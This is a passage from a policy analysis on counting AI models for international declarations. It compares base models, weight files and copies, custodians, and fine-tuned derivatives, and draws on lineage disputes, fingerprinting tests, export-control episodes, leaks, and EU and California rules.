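Huawei's research division denied the allegation, saying it had developed Pangu independently and not by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in the code that Huawei released, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei said it had followed the relevant standards when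 using other developers' open-source code. That could explain the notice, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the weights.

The correlation is harder to explain away, but it is not proof. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the same measure and several others on more than 110 pairs of models. The measure gave high scores to pairs that shared a base model, as HonestAGI had assumed. However, its scores for independently trained pairs overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same developer, so it is imprecise. The accusers' online repository has since disappeared, and no neutral body settled the matter at the time.

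China has two base models here if Huawei is right, and one base model and one derivative if HonestAGI is right. If Alibaba were an American company, the same dispute would determine which country's declaration should include the model's origin. Even full access to Huawei's records might not settle the dispute. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, more than State A's developer used for M. Most engineers would call a run of that size pre-training even if it started from Qwen's weights, so Pangu's status would then depend on whether the rule classifies models by their starting weights or by the training done afterwards.

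### Naver's borrowed component

South Korea's government had to rule on a similar question in January 2026. It was funding a national AI model, and five consortia were competing to build it. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that two of them were eliminated in the first round. NC AI scored too low. Naver Cloud scored high enough, according to VentureSquare, but the science ministry found that its model did not meet the originality standard.

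The problem was the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers that the language model can process. Naver had used the encoder weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Asia Business Daily says that Naver left the weights unmodified, while Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* says that it fine-tuned them and used some. The ministry's rule, as quoted by Asia Business Daily, allowed developers to use open-source models only if they could show that they had reinitialised the weights (reset them to fresh starting values) and retrained them on their own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the Qwen part played a minimal role. The ministry did not consider this explanation because Naver submitted it after the evaluation had begun.

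The ministry was choosing whom to fund, and its rule is stricter than a count of base models needs to be. Someone counting pre-training runs could reasonably credit South Korea with a new base model and record the encoder as a foreign part. The case shows that a model can have more than one origin. Developers commonly assemble models that handle images or sound from separately trained components, so a rule that assigns each model to a single run must specify which component determines the run. The finding did not exclude Naver from state projects. In September 2026 the same ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a national model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

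Huawei and Naver both had reasons to present their models as original, because originality brought Huawei prestige and Naver public money. A limit on the number of base models would reverse this incentive. A government close to its limit would want to declare a new model as a derivative of an old one, so inspectors would have to look for false derivatives as well as undisclosed borrowing.

### Testing for descent

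Several research groups published tests in 2026 that try to determine which model another was derived from without relying on the developer's word. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that examines weights. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning changes a base model's weights very little, whereas two models that started from different random weights have almost nothing in common at any given position.

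The tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each matrix. It derives their positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads two models of the same shape at the same places. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of roughly 15 gigabytes. From these samples it compiles a fingerprint with four kinds of evidence: the spread curves from the Pangu dispute, some small vectors that training adjusts alongside the matrices, the sampled weights themselves, and the leading singular values, which describe a matrix's overall shape and survive some attempts at disguise. It compares the fingerprint with those of 37 known base models and converts the similarities into a probability of descent. At 0.90 or more it reports a match, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports the evidence as suggestive but inconclusive.

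Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent. The tool identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66. Because the samples are small, these results are still compatible with a true success rate of about 80 per cent and, if the 107 comparisons were independent, a false-alarm rate of nearly 3 per cent.

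The tool handles quantisation well. A 4-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape, so an inspector could trace State A's compressed files to M. The tool handles changes to a model's architecture less well. According to *FNF* (2026), the developers of SOLAR-10.7B took the weights of Mistral-7B and expanded the model from 32 layers to 48. The tool found no match between the two because it cannot yet align models of different depth. It also cannot detect distillation, which copies no weights. A lineage test of this kind would therefore treat State A's small model as unrelated to M and support the rival that counts two.

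Leading companies rarely let outsiders see their weights, but the test in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's answers. The researchers give the suspect model and a set of candidate parents the same 100,000 unfinished sentences and record which token each model would produce next. For each candidate, they calculate how often it disagrees with the suspect. To check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they shuffle the scores among the candidates a thousand times and count how often an equally close match appears. If one hardly ever appears, they add the closest candidate to a list of probable ancestors, remove it from the pool and repeat the test until no remaining candidate stands out.

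They collected 455 models from the Hugging Face platform and set the permitted rate of missed ancestors at 5 per cent. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the method found both in 96 per cent of cases, and its lists had 2.1 names on average, so it rarely listed a wrong model. But none of the 455 models had more than three billion parameters, and M has a trillion. The method can also identify the true parent only if it is among the candidates, and an undeclared base model would not be.

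Heavy modification can defeat tests based on outputs. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traced sets of images from lightly altered image generators to the right base model in 551 of 576 cases, but succeeded in 1 of 360 cases for models heavily retrained for a particular style.

Similarity also does not show which of two models came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer the order from the fact that a descendant retains some of what its parent learned from its fine-tuning examples. They built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. Their main method identified the correct parent 74 per cent of the time with the fine-tuning examples and 56 per cent with only similar ones. A random guess would be right about one time in six. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns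 to given answers, which not every developer discloses.

The weight-based test's need for weights is probably a smaller obstacle for states than it seems. A modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes, far too little to rebuild a model from. A government might therefore hand over fingerprints without giving away its models, which would ease the trade-off between monitoring and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors would still need some assurance that the fingerprint came from the model in question rather than a harmless substitute.

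The tests are less suited to catching false claims of parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir set their thresholds to avoid false accusations, so their tool will often return no verdict where an arms inspector would want one. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does address false claims, but its method requires the weights of both models and the parent's weights at the start of its training.

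### The unit against the four tests

It is fairly clear what counts as one base model as long as developers train each one separately from scratch. The difficult cases are distillation, upcycling, borrowed components and long further training of an old model. These cases are few enough that negotiators could write a rule for each, but they could become more common if a treaty gave developers a reason to use them. The compute threshold affects the count more than any of these cases. Lowering it from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP would have multiplied Epoch's 2025 total by about ten.

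A government cannot easily inflate or shrink the number of base models. Adding one takes a large training run, and copying or renaming a model has no effect. A developer that deletes M cannot show that no copy survives, whereas a crew can blow up a missile silo in view of a satellite. In practice, the count can therefore only rise unless the parties accept a promise of deletion. The easiest evasion, which paragraph 23 leaves open, is to build each new model from an old one.

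A count of base models is easier to check than a count of anything that can be copied, because inspectors can look for the training run instead of the model. Baker and colleagues' verification scheme covers large runs. This helps with future runs, but for existing models inspectors would depend on company records and lineage tests. Because the count goes by a model's origin, it would also miss any base model that a state had stolen or downloaded.

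The unit is weakest on relevance. Suppose a billion people and every ministry in State A use M, while only a few hundred researchers use State B's one base model, which is the same size. Both governments would declare one base model. The count also ignores what developers do after pre-training, so DeepSeek's R1 would not have changed China's total.

One argument for counting base models is that present use is a poor guide to what a state could do. Once a base model exists, its owner can move from a few hundred users to millions without another pre-training run, whereas a state without one must first train, steal or download one. This is a good reason to tell other states about each new run, particularly if they fear a sudden jump in ability. It is less persuasive to a rival that worries about how much work AI already does for State A's economy or armed forces. State B could catch up with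 State A only if it had enough chips to run its model for a billion people, and other states could not learn whether it had them from its declaration of one base model.

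## Counting weight files and their copies

A count of base models misses any model that a state stole or downloaded. To include those, officials could count the weight files a state stores instead of the models it trained. State A keeps its files on ordinary disks, where an engineer with the right permissions can list them in seconds. The length of the list depends on what the engineer treats as one file.

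### Nine, 180 or 36,000

"Weight file" can mean a particular set of numbers, much as a novel's title refers to the text and not to any printed volume. It can also mean one stored copy of those numbers. Engineers also use the term more narrowly for each piece of a copy that they have split because it is too large to handle whole.

State A has three fine-tuned versions of M and stores each at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, which take 2, 1 and 0.5 terabytes. These nine sets of weights total 10.5 terabytes and would fit on one large hard drive. State A stores all nine at each of its 20 sites.

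| What the official counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sets of numbers | 3 versions × 3 precisions | 9 |
| Complete stored copies | 9 sets × 20 sites | 180 |
| Files, if every copy has 200 pieces | 180 × 200 | 36,000 |
| Files, if every piece is 10 gigabytes | 3 versions × 20 sites × (200 + 100 + 50) | 21,000 |

The last two rows describe the same data and differ only in the engineers' habits. Meta's LLaMA, a family of four language models from 2023, came in 15 weight files, with one for the smallest model and two, four and eight for the larger ones. Meta split each model according to the number of chips it would run on.

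Counting complete copies seems the most natural choice, but it also has hard cases. The weights in the memory of State A's 500 replicas are copies too, and including them would raise the total from 180 to 680. Storage systems often spread a file over many disks with some redundancy, so that no single disk has all of it. An engineer could also combine the weights with an equally long string of random digits, then send the result to one country and the random string to another. Each file alone is noise, so neither country has a copy, but anyone with both files can restore the model exactly.

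Copies also move quickly. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can send M at full precision (two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits) in about 27 minutes and the 4-bit copy in less than seven. Over a household connection of 100 megabits a second, the 4-bit copy would take about 11 hours.

### What a hash identifies

Engineers identify files with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method mixes the file into a running 256-bit value, 64 bytes at a time, and the final value is the hash. It is 64 characters long when written out, whether the file is a single sentence or two terabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

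This makes hashes useful in a declaration. State A could hand over nine hashes, 288 bytes in total, without revealing anything a rival could use to rebuild M. An inspector at one of the 20 sites could then hash a file there and confirm that it was on the list. If the same hash later turned up on a criminal's server, State A would know which version had leaked. But identical copies have identical hashes, so the list would identify the nine sets of numbers without showing how many copies of each exist.

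A hash is also very easy to evade. Changing the last binary digit of one 16-bit weight in a trillion-weight model typically alters that weight by less than one per cent and leaves the rest unchanged. No user would notice, but the file's hash would be completely different. Saving the weights in another format or encrypting them also changes the hash.

Reordering can change most of the file without changing the model. Many layers of a language model contain thousands of units whose order does not affect the output, as long as each unit keeps its connections. A layer with 10,000 such units has about 10³⁵⁶⁵⁹ possible orders, and nearly every one would give the file a different hash. Inspectors can therefore use hashes to confirm what an honest government has declared, but they would need lineage tests, which tolerate some changes, to recognise a disguised copy.

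### Weights in American export law

The United States has twice tried to treat model weights as a controlled item. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed the first export controls on weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that the rule applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses. The rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, so M would have fallen below it.

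Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that open-weight models were exempt. The legal reason, according to the National Law Review, is that American export regulations do not cover published software and technology. There was also a practical reason, since licensing officers cannot control a file that anyone can download. The result was still odd, because a developer could end the control on its weights by publishing them, even though publishing lets the copies multiply.

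The exemption also applied to some closed models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule did not cover a model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2×10²⁶ would have dropped out of the controls that day, even though its files had not changed. If declarations used the same rule, a state's declaration could shrink because a developer in another country published a model.

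A licence would have authorised a transfer, so the department did not need to know how many copies a company kept in the United States. The department never put the rule into practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

In the second attempt, on 12 June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). According to Lawfare, the government had previously used such controls on chips but never on a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June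 in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026).

The government said it was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting the models to ignore their safeguards. That concern is about use, and the order covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. Customers of a hosted model exchange text with it but never receive a weight file, so a count of copies could have stayed the same throughout June while the public lost access to both models.

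No general American control on weights has replaced the 2025 rule. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the department had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the export classification for weights among the provisions removed. The new controls cover chips and remote access to them. They require a licence when a data centre supplies companies from China and certain other countries with more processing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The department could still send another company a letter like Anthropic's.

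### Leaks and thefts

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to a full download on the message board 4chan. The four models totaled about 235 gigabytes. Within days a programmer had compressed the smallest one to 4 bits per weight and run it on a laptop. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies people had already saved, and nobody could have listed everyone who had one.

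Another model leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a file called "miqu". Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. The copy's hash would not have matched the original's, because compression changes the weights.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's complete weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest confirmed case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (林, *警惕AI資安風險*, 2026). On 9 November it revised this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete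 models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

Fireworks therefore took about a month to discover that the intruders had reached model data. A government that had relied on the first notice would have made a false declaration to other states in good faith. The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a half-trained model or one with pieces missing. A thief with 150 of the 200 pieces of M does not have a working model, but might be able to reconstruct the missing pieces for less than the cost of training from scratch. Negotiators would have to decide how much of a model counts as a copy.

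The public record probably understates theft, because an owner whose weight file is copied still has the original and may not notice. A count of copies would also miss distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a September 2026 warning from three American security agencies that Chinese companies were distilling leading American models.

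### Who declares a stolen copy?

Suppose hackers working for State B copy the 4-bit file of one version of M. State A still has 180 copies and can truthfully repeat its last declaration. State B's total rises from zero to one and could reach 180 by the evening. Other governments would learn about the theft from State A's declaration only if it also reported which version State A had lost control of, when, and who might have it.

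Third countries would want this information because someone could use M against them. State A has reason to withhold it, because the report would embarrass the developer, show State B that State A had detected the theft, and perhaps reveal how. State A may also have nothing to report at first, as the Fireworks case suggests, so a duty to report would have to start when a theft is discovered and allow for corrections.

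If State B declared M honestly, it would be admitting that it stole the model. A treaty could make honesty easier by requiring each government to declare which models it has, but not how it got them. State A would probably object that this gives stolen models a kind of official recognition. But if governments also had to declare the origin of every model, State B would have a strong reason to leave M out or present it as its own work.

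A copy stolen by a private criminal group is even harder to assign to a state. If each state declares every copy on its territory, its government has to report files it may not know about. If states declare only what their own agencies and licensed companies have, nobody declares the stolen copy. After a public leak on the scale of LLaMA's, any government can download the model within hours, so counting copies of it makes little sense.

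### Proving deletion

Suppose State A promises to retire one version of M and delete all 60 copies. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe the disks at all 20 sites. But if an employee had copied the weights to a portable drive the day before, that 61st copy would survive, and nothing at the sites would show it.

Nuclear inspectors are better placed because they can compare the material a plant has produced with the material they find, and a shortfall needs an explanation. This method does not work for weights because, unlike uranium, they can be copied. The records of M's training run would look the same whether the developer later made one copy or a thousand.

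State A might try to avoid the problem by storing M only in encrypted form and then destroying the key, which would disable every encrypted copy at once. But a 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper, so it is even easier to hide than the weights.

In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described proofs of secure erasure, which show that a small device such as a sensor has been wiped. The inspector fills the device's entire memory with random data, then gives the device a calculation it can complete only if it has kept all of that data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that passes has no room left for anything else.

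A simplified example with a disk shows why this works. Suppose State A secretly keeps a 4-bit copy of M on a 20-terabyte disk. To make room, it has to discard half a terabyte, or 2.5 per cent, of the inspector's data. The inspector then asks for the values stored at 200 random positions. The chance that all of them miss the discarded data is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and checking more positions would reduce it further.

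The proof holds only if the inspector knows the disk's true capacity, since a hidden extra chip could hold what the test pushes out. The disk must also have no connection to other storage during the test, or the state could move M elsewhere and bring it back afterwards. Even then, the result applies only to one device at one moment. Inspectors could use it to clear known machines, for example when a company closes a data centre, but they would learn nothing about a disk hidden in someone's home. Access logs and staff interviews could make it riskier to hide a copy, but they cannot establish that none exists.

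### Counting custodians

Someone who favours counting files could reply that these difficulties are exaggerated for the most important models. Leading models are very large, their developers guard them closely, and a copy is useless without expensive chips. The organisations that a developer authorises to hold a copy should therefore be few and fairly stable, and a declaration could count these custodians instead of copies. State A would then declare one custodian, because a single developer runs all 20 of its sites.

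The argument from size is partly right. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the systems where it stores weights, and Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. At one megabit a second, the 4-bit copy of M would take 46 days to transfer, which gives security staff time to notice. But an insider could bypass the network with a portable drive. The cost of hardware would stop many criminals from running M, but it would hardly stop a rival government, because a handful of data-centre chips can hold the 4-bit copy.

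Developers already control who may have their weights, and governments can build on this. According to Akin, the 2025 rule would have attached security conditions to places abroad where companies stored advanced models. Mayer Brown reports that the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners during the Anthropic dispute. Officials who take this approach need the holders' names and addresses, but they don't need to know how many backups each holder makes.

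States still need to define a custodian. At Fireworks, customers supplied models and data, Fireworks ran the service, and an outside cloud provider hosted some of the machines. In the second October breach, hackers reached Fireworks' development machines through that provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A list of the companies to which a developer had formally given its weights could leave out the cloud provider.

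One workable rule would count every organisation that can obtain the complete weights in usable form. A cloud company that stores encrypted files would count only if it could decrypt them. If a model were split into two files held in different countries, the custodian would be whoever could bring the files together.

A custodian list can also help trace a leak. The developer can change a few unimportant numbers in each custodian's copy so that each copy has its own hash. If one of these copies appears online unaltered, the developer can use its hash to identify the custodian it came from. A careful thief would alter the file again, and tracing it would then require a more durable watermark. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark.

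### Copies and custodians against the four tests

Counting complete copies scores poorly on determinacy, since honest officials could report either 180 or 680 for State A. Copies are also very easy to add or remove, because a short script could double State A's total overnight and another could delete the extras before an inspector arrived. Hashes would let the inspector check declared copies, but there is no construction site or factory gate where the inspector could look for undeclared ones.

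The number of copies also has little to do with what other states fear, because a single copy is enough to give a state the model. Additional copies protect against losses such as a fire at one site, but give thieves more places to try. For most purposes, a rival needs to know only whether a state has at least one usable copy. States could declare this with a yes or no for each model, whatever its origin. Checking a "no" would still depend mainly on intelligence gathering.

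Counting custodians does better on the first three tests. Once negotiators agree on a definition, two officials should usually reach the same total. Adding a custodian takes contracts, secure storage and staff, although a merger between two cloud companies would lower the count even if no files moved. Inspectors could visit each declared custodian and examine its records, but they would have no list of unauthorized holders.

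The number of custodians mainly measures how exposed a model is to theft, which is useful to know but may not be a rival's main concern. A government would declare one custodian for a powerful military model kept in a single bunker, but 40 for a medical model if it let 40 hospitals keep copies.

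## Counting fine-tuned derivatives and open-weight models

The 40 hospitals with copies of a medical model would probably modify it. Each could train its copy further on its own patients' records, and the country might then have 41 models that answer differently, all from one pre-training run. A count of derivatives would include these models, but it would also include many trivial ones, because anyone who has downloaded a model can make a new version in minutes. State A's developer made three fine-tuned versions of M, while outsiders have made 5,000 versions of the small model the developer published.

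### What each kind inherits

Engineers use "derivative" for several kinds of model that have little in common.

| Kind | What its maker does | What passes to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains some or all of the weights further | The architecture and most of what the parent learned |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on and leaves the parent's weights alone | Everything, but the add-on is useless without the parent |
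| Quantised version | Stores the same weights at lower precision | Nearly all abilities, usually with some loss of accuracy |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models | Weights from every parent |
| Distilled model | Trains a model on another model's outputs | Some of the teacher's abilities, but none of its weights |

Adapters are awkward to count because they are not complete models. Suppose one of M's matrices has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method, the engineer freezes these numbers and trains two thin matrices, one of 10,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 10,000. Together the thin matrices contain 320,000 numbers, or 0.32 per cent of the full matrix. The computer adds their product to the original matrix. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole of M would take up about 6.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, compared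 with two terabytes for M itself. An operator can load M once and attach a different adapter for each customer. With 100 adapters, an official could reasonably report one model, 100 or 101.

Merging makes it easy to inflate a count. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model usually have weights similar enough for an engineer to average them and get a working model. The engineer can also mix them in unequal proportions, so changing the mix one percentage point at a time, from 1:99 to 99:1, would produce 99 new models without any training.

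### Two million models on one platform

Most published derivatives are on Hugging Face, an American company's platform where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied all 1.86 million models listed there at the time. The researchers collected each model's metadata, a short structured record that includes its licence, task and creation date. They also downloaded the model cards, which are longer descriptions written by developers. One type of metadata tag names the parent from which a model was fine-tuned, quantised, adapted or merged, and the researchers used these tags to draw family trees.

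One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are only quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants. An official could count the family as 147 models, as 134 after removing the 13 quantised children, or as one by counting only base models.

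The trees depend on what uploaders report. If a developer leaves the parent tag blank, the new model appears to have no ancestor. Only 67 per cent of the models had a card, and Laufer and colleagues found that the cards tend to get shorter from parent to child. Some developers also attach a more permissive licence to a derivative than the parent's terms seem to allow, so a licence is weak evidence of where a model came from. Lineage tests could fill some of these gaps, but somebody would have to run them on a very large number of files.

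*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the platform's total at more than two million models. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. A sample of 2,875 of the most downloaded models accounted for almost half. If State A's 5,000 derivatives followed the same pattern, a threshold of 200 downloads would reduce the count to about 2,300. However, download figures are easy to inflate with a script, and they do not show what anyone did with the model.

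The platform's records often didn't show which model another was derived from, so the researchers hired trained annotators to fill in this information for the 2,875 models. A government office could do the same for a few thousand models, but probably not for two million.

### The EU's one-third rule

Officials could shorten the list by counting only derivatives that differ substantially from their parents. The European Commission has a similar rule for companies that modify someone else's model and so fall outside its lifecycle rule. Under section 3.2 of its guidelines, such a company becomes the modified model's provider under the AI Act only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

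M took 6×10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold is 2×10²⁵ FLOP. State A's small model took 4.8×10²³ FLOP, counting only the computation that directly adjusted its weights, so its threshold is 1.6×10²³ FLOP. An outsider would reach that threshold only after training the small model on another 3.3 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb for training computation. A fine-tune on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, would take about 4.8×10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of the threshold. Probably none of the 5,000 derivatives would count.

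The European Commission intended the threshold to be high. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, they have to document only their own changes and the new training data. A declaration could similarly give a derivative a short entry that points to a full entry for its parent.

A modifier may not know how much computation the original model took, since many developers keep this secret. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) for other general-purpose models.

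The final rule is narrower than the Commission's draft. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the threshold now applies only to outside modifiers, not to the original developer. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, explain that the draft would also have used the one-third threshold to distinguish a developer's new models from new versions of its old ones. If State A's developer had trained M on another ten trillion tokens, State A would have had a second model under the draft, but it would still have only one under the final guidelines.

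Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after pre-training may have taken 40 per cent of the total computation for OpenAI's o1, or two-thirds as much as pre-training itself. An outside company that did this much work on someone else's model would become the provider of a new model, but a developer that did it in-house would still have the same model.

### Ten small changes

Suppose a company modifies M ten times in a row, using 10²⁵ FLOP each time. In total it uses 10²⁶ FLOP, more than M's original training took. Whether the company ever crosses the one-third threshold depends on how officials make the comparison.

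| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Each change against M's original training | Every change is one-sixth of the original, so none crosses |
| Each change against all the training before it | The share falls from one-sixth to one-fifteenth, so none crosses |
| The running total against M's original training | The third change crosses, because two changes only equal a third |
| Each change against the fixed line for a modifier who does not know M's computation | All ten cross |

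Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle whether successive changes count together. The firm advises companies to keep a running total anyway, because elsewhere the Commission emphasises the whole lifecycle and cumulative computation. Even with a running total, the threshold is uncertain, because the Commission accepts estimates of training computation within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 6×10²⁵ FLOP for M might have used anything from 4.2×10²⁵ to 7.8×10²⁵. The true threshold could then be as low as 1.4×10²⁵, which the company would cross with its second change.

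The last row of the table is odd because its changes are the same as those in the first row. Ten changes judged separately produce no new provider if M's developer publishes how much computation was used to train M, but the first change produces one if the developer keeps the figure secret and nobody outside can estimate it. In a declaration between states, one company's decision whether to publish that figure could therefore raise or lower another country's total.

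Ten companies could also each make one change and pass the model along. The guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of different modifiers. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft had a partial one, under which a modifier also became a provider if its work pushed the combined computation above 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They welcomed it as a way to stop developers from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a project among several firms. It would not have applied to M, which is above that threshold before anyone modifies it.

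### Measuring behaviour instead

The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Hacker and Holweg point out that even slight fine-tuning can make a model behave in harmful ways that its developer did not expect. A company that trains a model on hate speech may use very little computation and still make it much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold for computation but add a simple assessment of consequences, and treat the company as a provider if either test shows a major change. This would catch more of the derivatives that other states worry about, although two officials could easily disagree about what counts as a major risk.

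Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined when a modified model should count as new in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They concluded that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, so any threshold is a choice that depends on policy and law. They proposed two ways to measure how much a model has changed, to which a threshold could be applied.

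One way is to test the original and the altered model and compare their behaviour directly. Each model gets a score for its ability in several broad areas, and the evaluator adds up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

where a₁ to aₙ are the original's scores and b₁ to bₙ are those of the altered model. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to other distances because it treats successive changes consistently. If each of ten changes raises one of M's scores by 0.2 and lowers none, the tenth version is exactly 2.0 away from M. With a threshold of 1.0, the sixth version would be the first to count as new, whether one company or ten had done the work. Evaluators would still have to compare each version with M, because no version differs from its immediate predecessor by more than 0.2. Unlike computation, behaviour can also return to where it started. A company that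 trains a skill into M and then removes it may have spent a great deal and produced nothing new.

An evaluator could instead compare the models' answers question by question. The study recommends a measure that corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 90 per cent of the questions. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so they would be expected to agree on about 65.3 per cent. Correcting for this expected agreement gives κ ≈ 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two models could have identical ability scores even though they disagree on one question in ten. Comparing answers is better at finding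 narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator asks. For general-purpose models, Pacchiardi and colleagues lean towards broad ability scores.

The cheaper way is to use proxies, such as the money, computation or data that went into a change, but no single proxy suits every kind of derivative. Cost, computation and data are not useful for measuring quantisation, for example, so the study measures only its strength, such as the reduction from 16 bits to 4. It also notes that removing an ability is much easier than adding one, so equal effort can have very different effects. To find out which proxies work, the study suggests altering a range of models by known amounts, testing them before and after, and setting a threshold only if the proxy predicts the change in ability. Until someone has done this for the common methods, the one-third threshold is a convention.

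The AI Act has another test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It depends partly on whether the provider foresaw a change in its first official assessment of the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, observes that providers can therefore choose how broadly to define that assessment. A state could similarly describe M so generally in its first declaration that almost any later version would fit.

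### When an exact copy is a derivative

California's legislature took the opposite approach in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large models. The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model, as well as copies combined with other software, altered after training without fine-tuning, or fine-tuned below a set amount of computation. A fine-tune that used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million counted as a covered model in its own right.

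The definition suited the bill's purpose because developers would have had to be able to shut down every covered model and derivative under their control, and a shutdown that missed exact copies would have been pointless. Used as a counting rule, the definition would have brought back all the difficulties of counting files. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have applied to M, but with a lower threshold, each of State A's 180 stored copies would have been either a covered model or a derivative.

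California's line for counting a modified model as new was a fixed amount of computation. For a model just above the bill's threshold, that amount was 30 per cent of the original computation, close to the EU's line. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, it would have been only 3 per cent. A fixed figure lets anyone check a modification without knowing how much computation the original used, but the same proportion of extra training can turn a large model into a new one and a smaller model only into a derivative.

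Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to any declaration that lists base models above a threshold but not their derivatives.

### Whose inventory?

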